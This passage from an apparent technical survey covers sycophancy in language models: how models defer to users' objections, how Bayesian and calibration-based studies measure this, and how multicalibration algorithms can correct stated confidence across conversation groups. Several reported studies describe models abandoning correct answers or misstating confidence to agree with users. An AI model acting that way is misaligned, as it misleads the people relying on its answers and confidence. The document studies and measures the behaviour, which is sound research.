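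In an ordinary conversation the model can see what it said earlier, so both biases operate at once, and in this experiment they largely offset each other. When an adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence in its own answer was on average 0.09 too high if the answer was visible and 0.30 too low if it was hidden. Errors in opposite directions cancel in these averages, so even the small one may hide larger errors. GPT-4o showed the same two biases. Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain them, because a deferential model would also give too much weight to agreement, and deference wouldn't make it more confident when it saw its own answer. However, their adviser was another model with a stated accuracy, and a model is rarely told how accurate a user is.

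### Asking the model for the missing quantities

Atwell and colleagues avoid the need for a stated accuracy by asking the model to estimate every term in Bayes' rule: how likely an outcome is, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did not occur. The evidence might be the country where someone does something that may or may not be acceptable there. The researchers use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of the outcome given the evidence, then compare it with the probability the model gives when asked directly. The method doesn't require a correct answer, so it also works for moral questions. But it tests whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other, and consistent estimates can still be badly calibrated.

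The models' stated probabilities were far from the implied ones even before a user offered an opinion. The root-mean-square gap was 0.20 for GPT-4o mini, 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Telling these models what the user believed changed the gap by about 0.03 at most.

One weakness of that comparison is that it keeps the implied probability the same when the user gives an opinion, which assumes that the opinion is worth nothing as evidence. Atwell and colleagues report that sycophancy increases the error of models that have already updated too far. This follows from their definitions, since any further move in the same direction takes the model further from a fixed target, so only the size of the increase is informative.

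Their other measure, which compares a user's opinion with the same opinion from a named third party, doesn't depend on that assumption. They report the shifts in log-odds. If the logarithms are natural, a shift of $s$ is the right response to a source with accuracy $e^s/(1+e^s)$ in the two-answer example. The table applies this conversion to the average shifts, so 50% means the opinion had no effect.

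| Model | Accuracy that would justify the shift: third party | Accuracy that would justify the shift: user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |

GPT-4o mini updated about as much as it should for a user who is right 60% of the time, which doesn't seem excessive, and it updated almost as much for a stranger. The two Llama models updated for the user but not for the stranger. This looks like sycophancy unless users are better informed than third parties, as they may be about their own negotiations or country.

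Atwell and colleagues used probabilities that the models stated in words, while Kumaran and colleagues used token probabilities, so their results are not directly comparable. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives another reason not to treat a model's stated confidence as a direct measure of how likely it is to be right.

### Yielding when the model is unsure

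Bayes' rule also implies that the same objection should overturn a weakly held answer more easily than a firmly held one. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave this way. They asked each model every multiple-choice question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) to see whether its answer varied. They then proposed a new option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose between it and its original answer. The table shows how often two of the seven models switched.

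| Questions | GPT-5.4, same answer every time | GPT-5.4, answers varied | Llama 3.3 70B, same answer every time | Llama 3.3 70B, answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 24.9% | 48.2% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 54.5% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 10.0% | 53.6% |

Both models yielded to the user more often when their answers had varied, although for GPT-5.4 the difference on diagnoses was tiny. A single flip rate therefore reflects both a model's deference and its ignorance of the subject, so a model can look more sycophantic on one set of questions simply because it knows less about them.

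Not every switch away from a perfectly consistent answer is sycophantic, although Guo and colleagues call such switches "pure sycophancy". A model can give the same wrong answer 100 times, and then it should reconsider. It may also switch because the new option looks better when it reconsiders the question, without deferring to anyone. In line with this, models switched more often when they found the suggestion plausible. They also generally switched more often when the suggestion came from an attending physician or a panel of senior economists, as they should if such people are usually right.

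### Scoring against a target of zero

The Pander Score uses a simpler standard, under which the user's attitude should have no effect. It measures the model's and the user's beliefs in log-odds, where independent pieces of evidence add up. A score of 100 means that the model moves as far as the user, which would therefore be correct if the user started from even odds and all their evidence was new to the model. A score of zero is correct if the user knows nothing that the model doesn't.

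Zero update is a sensible target for the questions that Botas and colleagues chose. Their 349 propositions are general claims about the world, such as whether daily social media use makes adolescents measurably more anxious, and most users' opinions add little to what a model learned in training. Two other language models screened the prompts, and the researchers dropped any that either model flagged as containing substantive new evidence. Zero would be the wrong target when a pharmacist disputes a dosage, and Botas and colleagues acknowledge that an unreasonably rigid model could do well on their test.

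The ranking of the models is also more reliable than how far their scores are from zero. Two language models wrote the prompts, and in conversation every model tested scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's. That gap is large, given that the flagship models' scores range from about 0 to 28, but the order of the models barely changed. The test uses single messages, so it measures deference to a view in the user's first prompt, not to an objection raised after the model has answered.

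### Sycophancy as a form of updating

If an objection is evidence, a model that gives way too easily may have a general fault in how it uses information rather than a specific tendency to please users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) defend this view in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They took questions that Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 had answered correctly, added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer, and varied the claim's source. Apparently credible sources, such as experts and lookup tools, changed the models' answers far more often than users did, and a source's influence grew with its stated accuracy. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that gave way mostly adopted the source's answer.

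The researchers also told the models that only a private grader would see the answer, and this made little difference to how often they followed the user. That counts against the idea that models give users the answer they want to hear while internally favouring another. It is weaker evidence about where the behaviour comes from, because a habit rewarded in training could persist even when no user will see the answer. Models also followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

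If this view is right, making a model less sycophantic may also make it worse at accepting corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% versus 78% of the time), but it also adopted suggestions from a credible source far less often (27% versus 98%), even though half of the suggestions were correct. System prompts that warned models against deferring to users also made them less responsive to other sources.

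Experiments on the weights of two small open models gave a similar result. The researchers found 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero, which hardly changed general performance. The models became less likely to accept false claims from users, but also less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. A second search, using only examples of reliable sources, found about a third of the same weights, whereas repeating the original search with fresh examples found 70% to 85% of them. The overlap is therefore substantial but far from complete.

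It seems possible for a model to separate correct suggestions from wrong ones to some extent. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B accepted many correct suggestions and very few wrong ones. But it may have done this by recognising the right answer when it saw it, which would not help on questions where the model has to rely on the user.

### Checking the result without knowing the likelihoods

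Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes' rule as an ideal and note that the quantities it needs are usually unknown in a real conversation. Someone who writes "I'm a nurse and that's wrong" gives no error rate, and may not be a nurse. They add that the weight a model should give such a claim depends on the system's role and on what is at stake. These factors should affect what the model does. For example, it might reasonably recommend a second opinion on an answer with confidence 0.95 if a mistake would be dangerous. But higher stakes don't make the answer less likely to be correct, so they shouldn't change the model's stated confidence.

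Developers can check that number without knowing the likelihoods. In the worked example, users disputed 380 answers, of which 240 were correct. A developer who didn't know the 70% and 30% rates could collect and grade the disputed answers and get the same 63%. They would need correct answers to grade against, but they wouldn't need a theory of why users object or how much users know.

Shapira and colleagues also argue that researchers should judge an update by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct, because good evidence sometimes supports a wrong answer. This is a fair objection to grading updates one at a time, but calibration is measured over many updates. A calibrated model that gives each of the 380 disputed answers a confidence of 0.63 should be wrong about 140 times, so no single error shows that it is miscalibrated.

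The 63% is an average over the users who objected, so it goes out of date if their reliability changes, and it can combine users whose objections call for very different responses. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions come from the 95% users in the first table and half from the uninformative ones. The reliable users dispute 115 answers, of which 20 are correct, and the uninformative users dispute 250, of which 200 are correct. In total, 220 of the 365 disputed answers are correct, or 60%. A model that kept its answer with confidence 0.60 in every dispute would be calibrated across all disputes, but 43 points overconfident when a reliable user objected and 20 points underconfident when an uninformative one did.

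## Multicalibration and the algorithm that achieves it

In the last example, a model that gave every disputed answer a confidence of 0.60 was calibrated across all disputes but 43 points overconfident when a reliable user objected. Ordinary calibration allows this because it treats all disputes as one group. With multicalibration, a developer can also list narrower groups, such as "the user claims to be a doctor" or "the user has objected twice", and confidence must match accuracy in each.

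*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness. In one example, a lender assigns the same low probability of repayment to everyone in a disadvantaged community. These predictions can be calibrated for the community as a whole and still hurt the members who would repay. Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated for every subgroup in a large collection, including overlapping ones. The mathematics doesn't depend on what is being grouped, so it also works for conversations.

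### The definition

Let $\mathcal{G}$ be a collection of context groups. A model's confidence is multicalibrated on $\mathcal{G}$, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if for every group $g$ in the collection and every confidence level $p$ that occurs in it,

$$\bigl|P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{conversation in } g) - p\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

Ordinary calibration is the special case with only one group, the set of all conversations. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exempt a small fraction of each group from the calibration requirement, because some confidence levels occur too rarely to matter.

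Multiaccuracy is weaker than multicalibration because it only requires the average confidence in each group to equal the group's accuracy. In the running example, 250 of the 500 conversations with pushback end in a correct answer. Suppose the model gives 250 of the final answers a confidence of 0.90 and the other 250 a confidence of 0.10, with no relation to which ones are correct. The average confidence is 0.50, which equals the group's accuracy, so multiaccuracy holds. But only half of the answers with confidence 0.90 are correct, so a user who relies on that number will trust them far too much. Multicalibration rules this out because it requires confidence to match accuracy at each confidence level within the group.

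### How the algorithm works

The standard method is a post-hoc correction that repeatedly finds the worst calibration error and fixes it. Detommaso and colleagues call their version iterative grouped histogram binning, a variant of the algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed. The method needs calibration data, which here means conversations labeled with the model's confidence, whether the final answer was correct, and which groups the conversation belongs to.

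For a group $g$ and a confidence level $p$, let $w_{p,g}$ be the share of all conversations that are in the group and have that confidence, and let $a_{p,g}$ be the accuracy of their answers. The algorithm aims for

$$\sum_p w_{p,g}\,(a_{p,g}-p)^2 \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } g,$$

where $\alpha$ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. It works as follows:

1. Round every confidence to the nearest multiple of $1/m$, where $m$ is $1/\alpha$ rounded up.
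2. Compute the sum above for each group, and stop if none exceeds $\alpha$.
3. Otherwise, find the group and confidence level with the largest weighted squared error, $w_{p,g}(a_{p,g}-p)^2$.
4. Change the confidence of those conversations from $p$ to the observed accuracy $a_{p,g}$, round it to the grid, and return to step 2.

Each pass through step 4 is a patch. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* describes its 2024 implementation, which saves the patches in a list and applies them one at a time to each new case. The order matters because whether a patch applies depends on the confidence that earlier patches produced. New conversations need no correctness label, but the software must be able to determine which groups they belong to.

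### The 1,000 conversations again

In the running example, every answer starts with a confidence of 0.70. Answers are correct in 90% of the 500 conversations without pushback and 50% of the 500 with it. The example uses $\alpha = 0.002$, so the grid has steps of 0.002, and it begins with two groups, "the user pushed back" and "the user did not".

Each group contains half the conversations and is off by 20 points, so each has a weighted squared error of 0.5 × 0.20², or 0.02. Because the errors are equal, the algorithm can patch either group first. One patch lowers the confidence to 0.50 for conversations with pushback, and the other raises it to 0.90 for those without. The confidence is then multicalibrated on these two groups.

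Now suppose that 250 of the users who pushed back were tentative and 250 were confident, and that the final answer was correct in 60% of the conversations with tentative users and 40% of those with confident users. Adding these two groups to the collection reveals a ten-point error in each, and two more patches remove these errors.

| Round | Conversations patched | Confidence before and after | Weighted squared error | Brier score after the patch |
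|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.70 everywhere | | 0.21 |
| 1 | With pushback | 0.70 to 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Without pushback | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 3 | Tentative pushback | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.0025 | 0.1675 |
| 4 | Confident pushback | 0.50 to 0.40 | 0.0025 | 0.165 |

If all four groups had been in the collection from the start, the algorithm would have applied its first patch to the confident users, whose initial error was 30 points. It would have reached the same final numbers in three rounds instead of four.

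A confidence of 0.40 can also help choose an answer. If the questions have only two options, the option the model rejected is right in 60% of the confident users' conversations, so software that switched to it would get 150 of those 250 answers right instead of 100. With more than two options, a low confidence doesn't identify a better answer.

The example also shows that a small $\alpha$ can be less strict than it looks. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the algorithm would have stopped after round 2, because an error of 10 points in a quarter of the conversations contributes only 0.0025. At that tolerance, a group containing a quarter of the conversations can have a typical error of 20 points, since 0.25 × 0.20² is 0.01, and a group with 1% of the conversations can have an error of any size. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the error relative to each group's size, but their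 theorems assume that every group makes up a minimum share of the cases.

### Why one pass is not enough

If groups never overlapped, a developer could correct each one separately and be finished. Overlap makes the corrections interfere with each other.

For example, a model might have confidence 0.50 in each of 300 disputed answers. The user only claims to be certain in 100 conversations, only names an alternative answer in another 100, and does both in the remaining 100. The model's final answers are correct in 60, 60 and 20 of these conversations, respectively. The groups "claims certainty" and "names an answer" both include the last 100 conversations, so each has 200 conversations and 80 correct answers. Each group's accuracy is 40%, so its confidence should fall by ten percentage points.

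Applying both corrections lowers the confidence in the overlap twice, to 0.30, and leaves the rest at 0.40. The average confidence in each group is then 0.35, so both groups go from overconfident to underconfident. Correcting the groups in turn doesn't work in a single pass either. Suppose the first patch lowers the confidence to 0.40 for all users who claim certainty. Among users who name an answer, the conversations at 0.40 are now those in the overlap, where only 20% of the model's answers are correct, so the next patch lowers them to 0.20. The conversations where users only claim certainty are still at 0.40, although 60% of the model's answers there are correct, so the first group has to be patched again. After four patches, the confidence is 0.20 in the overlap and 0.60 everywhere else in the two groups, and both groups are calibrated at every level.

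Multiaccuracy is easier to achieve, because a single regression can correct all the groups at once. It adds an adjustment $\lambda_g$ to the confidence of every conversation in group $g$ and chooses the adjustments that minimise the Brier score. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $\lambda_g$ is zero:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Brier}}{\partial \lambda_g} = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i \text{ in } g} (\hat p_i - y_i) = 0.$$

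The sum of confidence minus outcome is therefore zero in every group, which is the definition of multiaccuracy. In the example, both adjustments are about −0.067. Confidence becomes 0.37 in the overlap and 0.43 elsewhere, which gives the correct average of 0.40 in both groups. But it is still 17 points too high in the overlap and 17 points too low elsewhere.

The four patches also corrected the confidence in the overlap, but only because of the numbers in this example. If 60 answers in the overlap and 40 in each of the other two sets had been correct, both groups would have had an accuracy of 50%. The algorithm would have changed nothing, even though confidence in the overlap would have been ten points too low. Multicalibration guarantees calibration on the overlap of two groups only if the overlap is in the collection.

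### Why the process stops

Every patch lowers the Brier score on the calibration data, apart from a small increase from rounding. Before a patch, the selected answers all have confidence $p$ and accuracy $a$, so their average Brier score is $(p-a)^2 + a(1-a)$, by the earlier decomposition. Setting their confidence to $a$ removes the first term. If they make up a share $w$ of the conversations, the overall score falls by $w(p-a)^2$, the quantity the algorithm used to select them. Each fall in the Brier score in the table therefore equals the weighted squared error beside it.

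The number of patches is limited because each one lowers the Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and the score can't fall below zero. Suppose $\alpha$ is at most one half and the algorithm has not yet stopped. Then some group has weighted squared errors that add up to more than $\alpha$. These errors are spread over at most $2/\alpha$ confidence levels, so the largest error is more than $\alpha^2/2$. A patch removes that error from the score. Rounding the new confidence to the grid then moves the confidence by at most $\alpha/2$, which adds back at most $\alpha^2/4$. Each round therefore lowers the Brier score by more than $\alpha^2/4$. Since the score starts at 1 or less, the algorithm stops after fewer than $4/\alpha^2$ rounds.

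This worst-case limit can be very loose. With $\alpha = 0.002$, it allows a million rounds, while the running example needed four. The limit doesn't depend on the number of groups, although each round takes longer when there are more groups to check.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used a similar argument but tracked the squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities. They also proved that any existing predictor can be made multicalibrated with at most a slight increase in squared error, and that if the correction changes the predictions substantially, they become more accurate. Many other fairness criteria lack this guarantee and can require a less accurate predictor.

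### Overfitting and three remedies

These guarantees apply directly to the calibration data. The basic algorithm can do much worse on new conversations because its corrections may fit chance patterns in that data.

A patch sets confidence to the accuracy observed among conversations in one group at one confidence level, and there may be very few of them. If the true accuracy is 70%, the accuracy in a random sample of ten conversations will typically be off by about 14 points. The algorithm also looks for the largest apparent errors, and when it searches many small sets, some of those errors will be due to chance. Each patch changes which conversations share a confidence level, so any noise in earlier patches affects later searches.

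Using fresh data for every patch would solve the last problem but require far more labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead borrowed a technique from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without revealing much about any individual record. Their algorithm checks its current estimate for a set against the data and receives the observed value, with some noise added, only if the estimate is clearly wrong. This limits how closely the patches can fit the particular sample, so the guarantee extends to new cases with less data than fresh samples for every patch would require.

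Detommaso and colleagues made three more practical changes:

- **Larger bins.** A patch applies to all conversations in a group with confidence at or below $p$, or at or above $p$, instead of exactly $p$. These sets contain more data. Perfect multicalibration means the same thing with either kind of set, provided that accuracy varies continuously with confidence.
- **Linear patches.** Confidence now varies within a bin, so the same shift for every conversation may not suit them all. The patch instead fits a straight line to the log-odds of confidence, with an intercept and a slope. Working in log-odds also keeps the result between 0 and 1.
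- **Early stopping.** The developer sets aside some of the labelled data and stops when a new patch no longer lowers the Brier score there. The algorithm also stops if the selected bin is too small.

The combined method is called iterative grouped linear binning. Tests of the separate changes showed that the larger bins accounted for most of the improvement. Linear patches without larger bins gave a worse Brier score than the basic algorithm on five of six datasets, probably because fitting two numbers to a small bin can lead to overfitting more easily than fitting one.

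### How much it helped in practice

Detommaso and colleagues tested these methods on six question-answering datasets and four open models released by 2023, including Mistral 7B. They measured confidence with P(True) and formed the groups by clustering similar prompts. They fitted each correction on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average Brier score across the four models. Linear scaling fits one curve to all the data, without groups.

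| Dataset | Uncorrected | Linear scaling | Multiaccuracy | Basic multicalibration | Revised multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.224 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.235 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.205 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
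| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

The basic algorithm did worse than linear scaling on every dataset because it overfit. The revised version did better, but it never beat linear scaling by more than 0.005 in Brier score. Linear scaling itself had lowered the score by between 0.025 and 0.27. Ordinary histogram binning, which sets the confidence in each bin to the bin's accuracy and ignores groups, as linear scaling does, performed about as well as linear scaling.

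The Brier score doesn't directly measure calibration within groups, so the researchers also measured the squared calibration error in each of 16 subject areas of MMLU. In this test, the groups came from a language model's labels for the questions. Averaged over the subjects with equal weight, the error was 0.091 without correction, 0.041 with the basic algorithm, 0.027 with linear scaling and 0.023 with the revised algorithm. The revised algorithm beat linear scaling in all 16 subjects, but usually by a small margin. Although the multiaccuracy regression used the group labels, its errors were almost exactly the same as those of linear scaling, which suggests that the labels added little information about accuracy beyond the confidence score.

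Grouping helps more when accuracy differs more between groups at the same confidence. On these benchmarks, all the groups seem to have shared most of the error, so a single curve could remove it. In the running example, a single curve can't help, and the whole fall in the Brier score, from 0.21 to 0.165, comes from using the groups.

Pushback could resemble either case. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B became much more overconfident after an objection, so a curve that suited its first answers would not suit later ones. The error in Gemma 2 9B's stated confidence on NQ was large but barely changed, so one curve might remove most of it. Detommaso and colleagues' results don't show which case is more typical, because none of the six benchmarks involved a user who objected.

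Evidence from outside language models also suggests that grouping isn't always worth the effort. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports that Hansen and colleagues found benchmark tasks on which ordinary calibration methods, such as isotonic regression, produced better multicalibration than a dedicated algorithm. Multicalibrating a model after training requires holding back labelled data that could have improved the model itself, and the correction has to make up for that loss.

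### Boosting without repeated rounding

The basic algorithm rounds confidence to a grid after every patch. A coarser grid makes confidence less precise, but a finer one leaves fewer conversations at each level. Because the rounding is repeated, a poorly chosen grid may do more damage as the algorithm runs.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Meta that doesn't round predictions between updates. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which build a prediction by adding up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees receive the current prediction along with features supplied by the developer, so they can find the groups themselves and learn a rule such as "lower the confidence if the user has objected twice and it is currently above 0.80".

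One round of this isn't enough, because correcting the predictions changes which cases share a prediction, and the new sets may be miscalibrated. The method therefore repeats the process, feeding in the corrected predictions and fitting new trees each time, until the error on held-out data stops falling. If the first round doesn't help, the method leaves the original predictions unchanged. It also limits how finely the trees can split cases with predictions near 0 or 1. Without this limit, if a handful of low-confidence answers were all wrong by chance, the trees could push their confidence to zero.

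In live tests at Meta, the method did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. In a larger set of more than 120 models, it improved ECE for 86%. The theory behind these results was limited, however. An analysis by Haimovich and colleagues (2026) bounded only the average error over a collection of groups, so confidence could be badly wrong in one important group, such as conversations with a confident user, if it was accurate in the others.

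Globus-Harris and Livni Navon proved a guarantee that covers every group. In round $t$, their algorithm replaces the current confidence $f_{t-1}(x)$ with

$$f_t(x) = a_t\bigl(x, f_{t-1}(x)\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the conversation and $a_t$ is the function, from a class chosen in advance, that gives the lowest Brier score. It stops when the best available function improves the score by less than a threshold $\delta$. Since the score starts at 1 or less, there can be at most $1/\delta$ updates. Only then does the algorithm sort the confidence values into $K$ equal-width bins and replace each value with the average confidence in its bin.

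The guarantee depends on which updates the class contains. If the updates can only shift confidence for a whole group at once, the result is multiaccurate. If they can shift a group's confidence within a single bin, the rounded result is multicalibrated, with an error of at most $K\sqrt{\delta} + 1/K$ when each conversation is either in a group or not. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in a group, multiplied by the group's share of all conversations. If one update can also raise confidence in some bins while lowering it in others, the bound improves to $\sqrt{\delta} + 1/K$. With 20 bins and a target error of 0.10, the single-bin updates could need up to 160,000 rounds, and the more flexible ones up to 400.

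The final rounding is necessary. Suppose accuracy follows confidence closely on average but alternates between ten points above and ten points below it over tiny intervals. A smooth confidence function can't follow these changes, so it is wrong by ten points at almost every exact value. Rounding groups these values into wider bins where the errors cancel, so the rounded confidence is nearly calibrated. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon proved that their procedure can produce this kind of error without the rounding.

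Removing the repeated rounding doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of labelled data required. The flexible updates that allow fewer rounds can also fit noise more easily, so the amount of data needed depends on the class of updates instead of the grid. The paper's results are entirely theoretical and don't show whether the method would correct a language model's confidence better than the simpler algorithm with larger bins.

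## Which conversation contexts can be protected

Multicalibration covers only the groups a developer chooses, so a developer who wants confidence to stay accurate under pushback has to decide which features of a conversation define those groups. Detommaso and colleagues allow groups based on almost any property of the question, the answer or the user, as long as the software can tell which groups a new conversation belongs to. Groups therefore can't be based on whether the user is right, which is the most important feature of a disagreement.

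### What the corrector can see

The corrector, the software that adjusts the confidence number after the model has answered, can read many features directly from the transcript. It can count the turns and, when answers have a fixed format, check whether the user named an alternative, whether the model changed its answer, and whether its final answer matches the user's. Other visible features depend on wording, such as how certain the user claims to be, what expertise they claim, and whether they assert something or ask a question.

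Some features take extra work to observe. If a user suggests an answer in the first message, the transcript doesn't show how the model would have answered without the suggestion. The developer can find out by asking the same question in a new conversation and leaving the suggestion out. Repeating the question also shows how much the model's answers vary. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the share of questions with varying answers ranged from about 4% for Gemma 3 27B on some tasks to about 75% for Olmo 3.1 32B. A group for questions on which the model's answers vary could therefore be tiny for one model and contain most conversations for another.

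The corrector cannot observe whether the user is right, whether the user is sincere (some people object only to test the model), or how much the user really knows. It can observe a user's claim of expertise, but the claim may be false.

A visible feature is useful only if it is related to the model's accuracy, and that relationship can differ between models. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with six types of challenge, including factual corrections, demands for evidence and claims that the model wasn't qualified to advise. After factual corrections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its original claim 23 points more often than at baseline, while DeepSeek 7B kept its claim 25 points less often. When users warned that the advice could cause harm, Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 20 points more often and GPT-5.2 kept it 25 points less often.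 An average over all the models would hide these differences, so a developer should choose and fit groups separately for each model. The study measured whether models kept their claims, so it suggests groups to try but doesn't show that confidence is wrong in them.

It also suggests that an apology is a poor sign that the model has changed its answer. Models kept their original claim in 59% of replies with an apology and 68% of replies without one.

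Features can also combine in ways that their separate effects don't predict. *AfriSyCo* (2026) cites medical question-answering experiments by Ping and colleagues in which conversational factors interacted strongly. An important combination therefore needs a group of its own.

### Why "the user is right" cannot be a group

Suppose the model's final answer is the one the user proposed. That answer is correct exactly when the user is right. Among conversations that end in agreement, therefore, at every confidence level $p$ that occurs,

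$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{model agrees},\ \text{user right}) &= 1,\\
P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{model agrees},\ \text{user wrong}) &= 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Calibration within a group requires these probabilities to equal $p$. Confidence would have to be exactly 1 whenever the model agreed with a user who was right, and exactly 0 whenever it agreed with a user who was wrong. The corrector would therefore need information about whether each user's answer was correct.

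More labelled data wouldn't solve the problem. The labels record which users were right in past conversations, so the algorithm could fit a perfect correction for each group. But a new conversation has no label, so the software couldn't determine which correction to apply.

In the earlier example of 1,000 two-option questions, the model's own answer is right on 800 and the user's is right on 700. If the model always adopts the user's answer, 700 of its final answers are correct. A constant confidence of 0.70 is then perfectly calibrated overall, but it is 30 points too low when the user is right and 70 points too high when the user is wrong.

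The requirement is less strict if the groups are "user right" and "user wrong", whether or not the model agrees. A model that ignored users and was right 80% of the time in both groups could give every answer a confidence of 0.80 and be calibrated in both. Sycophancy makes this impossible because it makes the model's accuracy depend on the user's. To match its accuracy in the forecasting experiments in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Llama 3.1 8B would need an average confidence of 0.93 when the user's suggestion was right and 0.17 when it was wrong, but the corrector can't see which group a conversation is in. The more a model defers to users, the closer these two required confidences get to 1 and 0.

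Once developers have graded the answers, they can still use whether the user was right in an audit. They can compare the model's average confidence in the correct suggestions it adopted with its average confidence in the wrong ones. A large difference means that the model's confidence helps people tell good suggestions from bad ones, while a constant 0.70 gives no difference. An audit can expose errors such as GPT-4's high confidence in wrong answers from the supposed expert in Çelebi and colleagues' study, but it doesn't provide a rule for correcting the model's confidence in the next conversation.

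### Visible stand-ins for a hidden group

A visible feature can sometimes serve as a proxy for a hidden one. In the example, it helps to know whether the model's first answer already matched the user's.

| Model's first answer | Conversations | User right | Calibrated confidence in the user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the user's | 620 | 560 | 0.90 |
| Differed, and the model then gave way | 380 | 140 | 0.37 |

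With these two groups, average confidence in the user's answer rises from 0.70 to 0.80 when the user is right and falls from 0.70 to 0.48 when the user is wrong. This is an improvement, but 0.48 is still high for wrong answers.

Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, proved a general limit on how large the remaining error can be. They studied data that doesn't record people's race or sex, so that other features have to stand in for it. Let $e$ be the share of all cases that the proxy puts in the wrong group. Then

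$$\text{error in hidden group} \le \text{error in proxy group} + \min\bigl(e,\ \sqrt{\text{Brier} \times e}\bigr).$$

Each error is again the group's average gap, weighted by its share of all cases. The hidden group and its proxy differ only in the misclassified cases, so only those cases can make the two errors differ. Each case contributes at most 1, which gives the first term in the minimum. The second term is smaller when the Brier score is below $e$, because a low Brier score means confidence can be far from the outcome in only a few cases.

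In the example, "the model gave way" is a proxy for "the user is wrong". It misclassifies 200 of the 1,000 conversations: 60 where the model and user agreed on a wrong answer and 140 where the model gave way to a user who was right. With the two corrected values, the Brier score is about 0.14 and the calibration error in the proxy group is zero, so the bound is about 0.17. Users are wrong in 30% of conversations, so the average gap in those conversations is at most 56 points. The actual gap is 48 points, so the bound is fairly tight, but confidence is still badly wrong. Because the proxy group's calibration error is already zero, only a more informative clue could reduce the gap.

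Bharti and colleagues had much better proxies. In California survey data with race removed, their proxy for the group "Black women" misclassified 3% of people, and their proxy for "white women" misclassified 12%. Multicalibrating an income predictor on the proxy groups lowered the guaranteed limit on its error in the true groups from 0.21 to 0.13. On a second task, with sex removed, the limit fell from 0.25 to 0.09, and for one model that read chest X-rays it fell from 0.42 to 0.13. Two other X-ray models started at 0.11 and 0.12 and improved very little because they were already nearly calibrated on the proxies.

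An equally good proxy for user correctness is hard to find, because predicting whether the user's answer is correct is nearly the same task as answering the question. A proxy for real expertise is easier to find, as it is for race or sex. A classifier might infer expertise from how a person writes, and a developer could check the classifier against users with verified credentials.

A proxy's usefulness also depends on who uses the system. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* simulated two populations whose messages included the same statements of certainty. In the first, users who said they were 80% sure were right 80% of the time, and those who said 20% were right 20% of the time. In the second, users were right half the time whatever they said. For a model that always deferred to the user, calibrated confidence would be 0.80 and 0.20 for the two statements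 in the first population, but 0.50 for both in the second. A developer can't tell from transcripts alone which population it has, so someone has to grade answers from conversations with its actual users.

### Three ways to build groups

The simplest way to identify a context is to write rules by hand. A rule can count objections, look for phrases such as "I'm certain", or compare the model's first and last answers. Rules take little compute and are easy to inspect. They work best for features with an exact definition, such as the turn number, but can miss unusual wording like "I'd bet my house on it".

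A second way is to cluster the text. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, and a clustering method then groups texts whose numbers are close. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, grouped questions by topic this way, producing between 27 and 42 overlapping groups for each of four benchmarks. The clusters largely followed recognisable subjects. On MMLU, for example, one cluster contained 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of the 31 college ones.

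Clustering doesn't require a list of features in advance, but the clusters may not reflect the features that matter. Clusters of whole conversations would probably reflect the subject more than the user's manner. A developer interested in pushback could cluster only the user's objections, though these also mention the subject.

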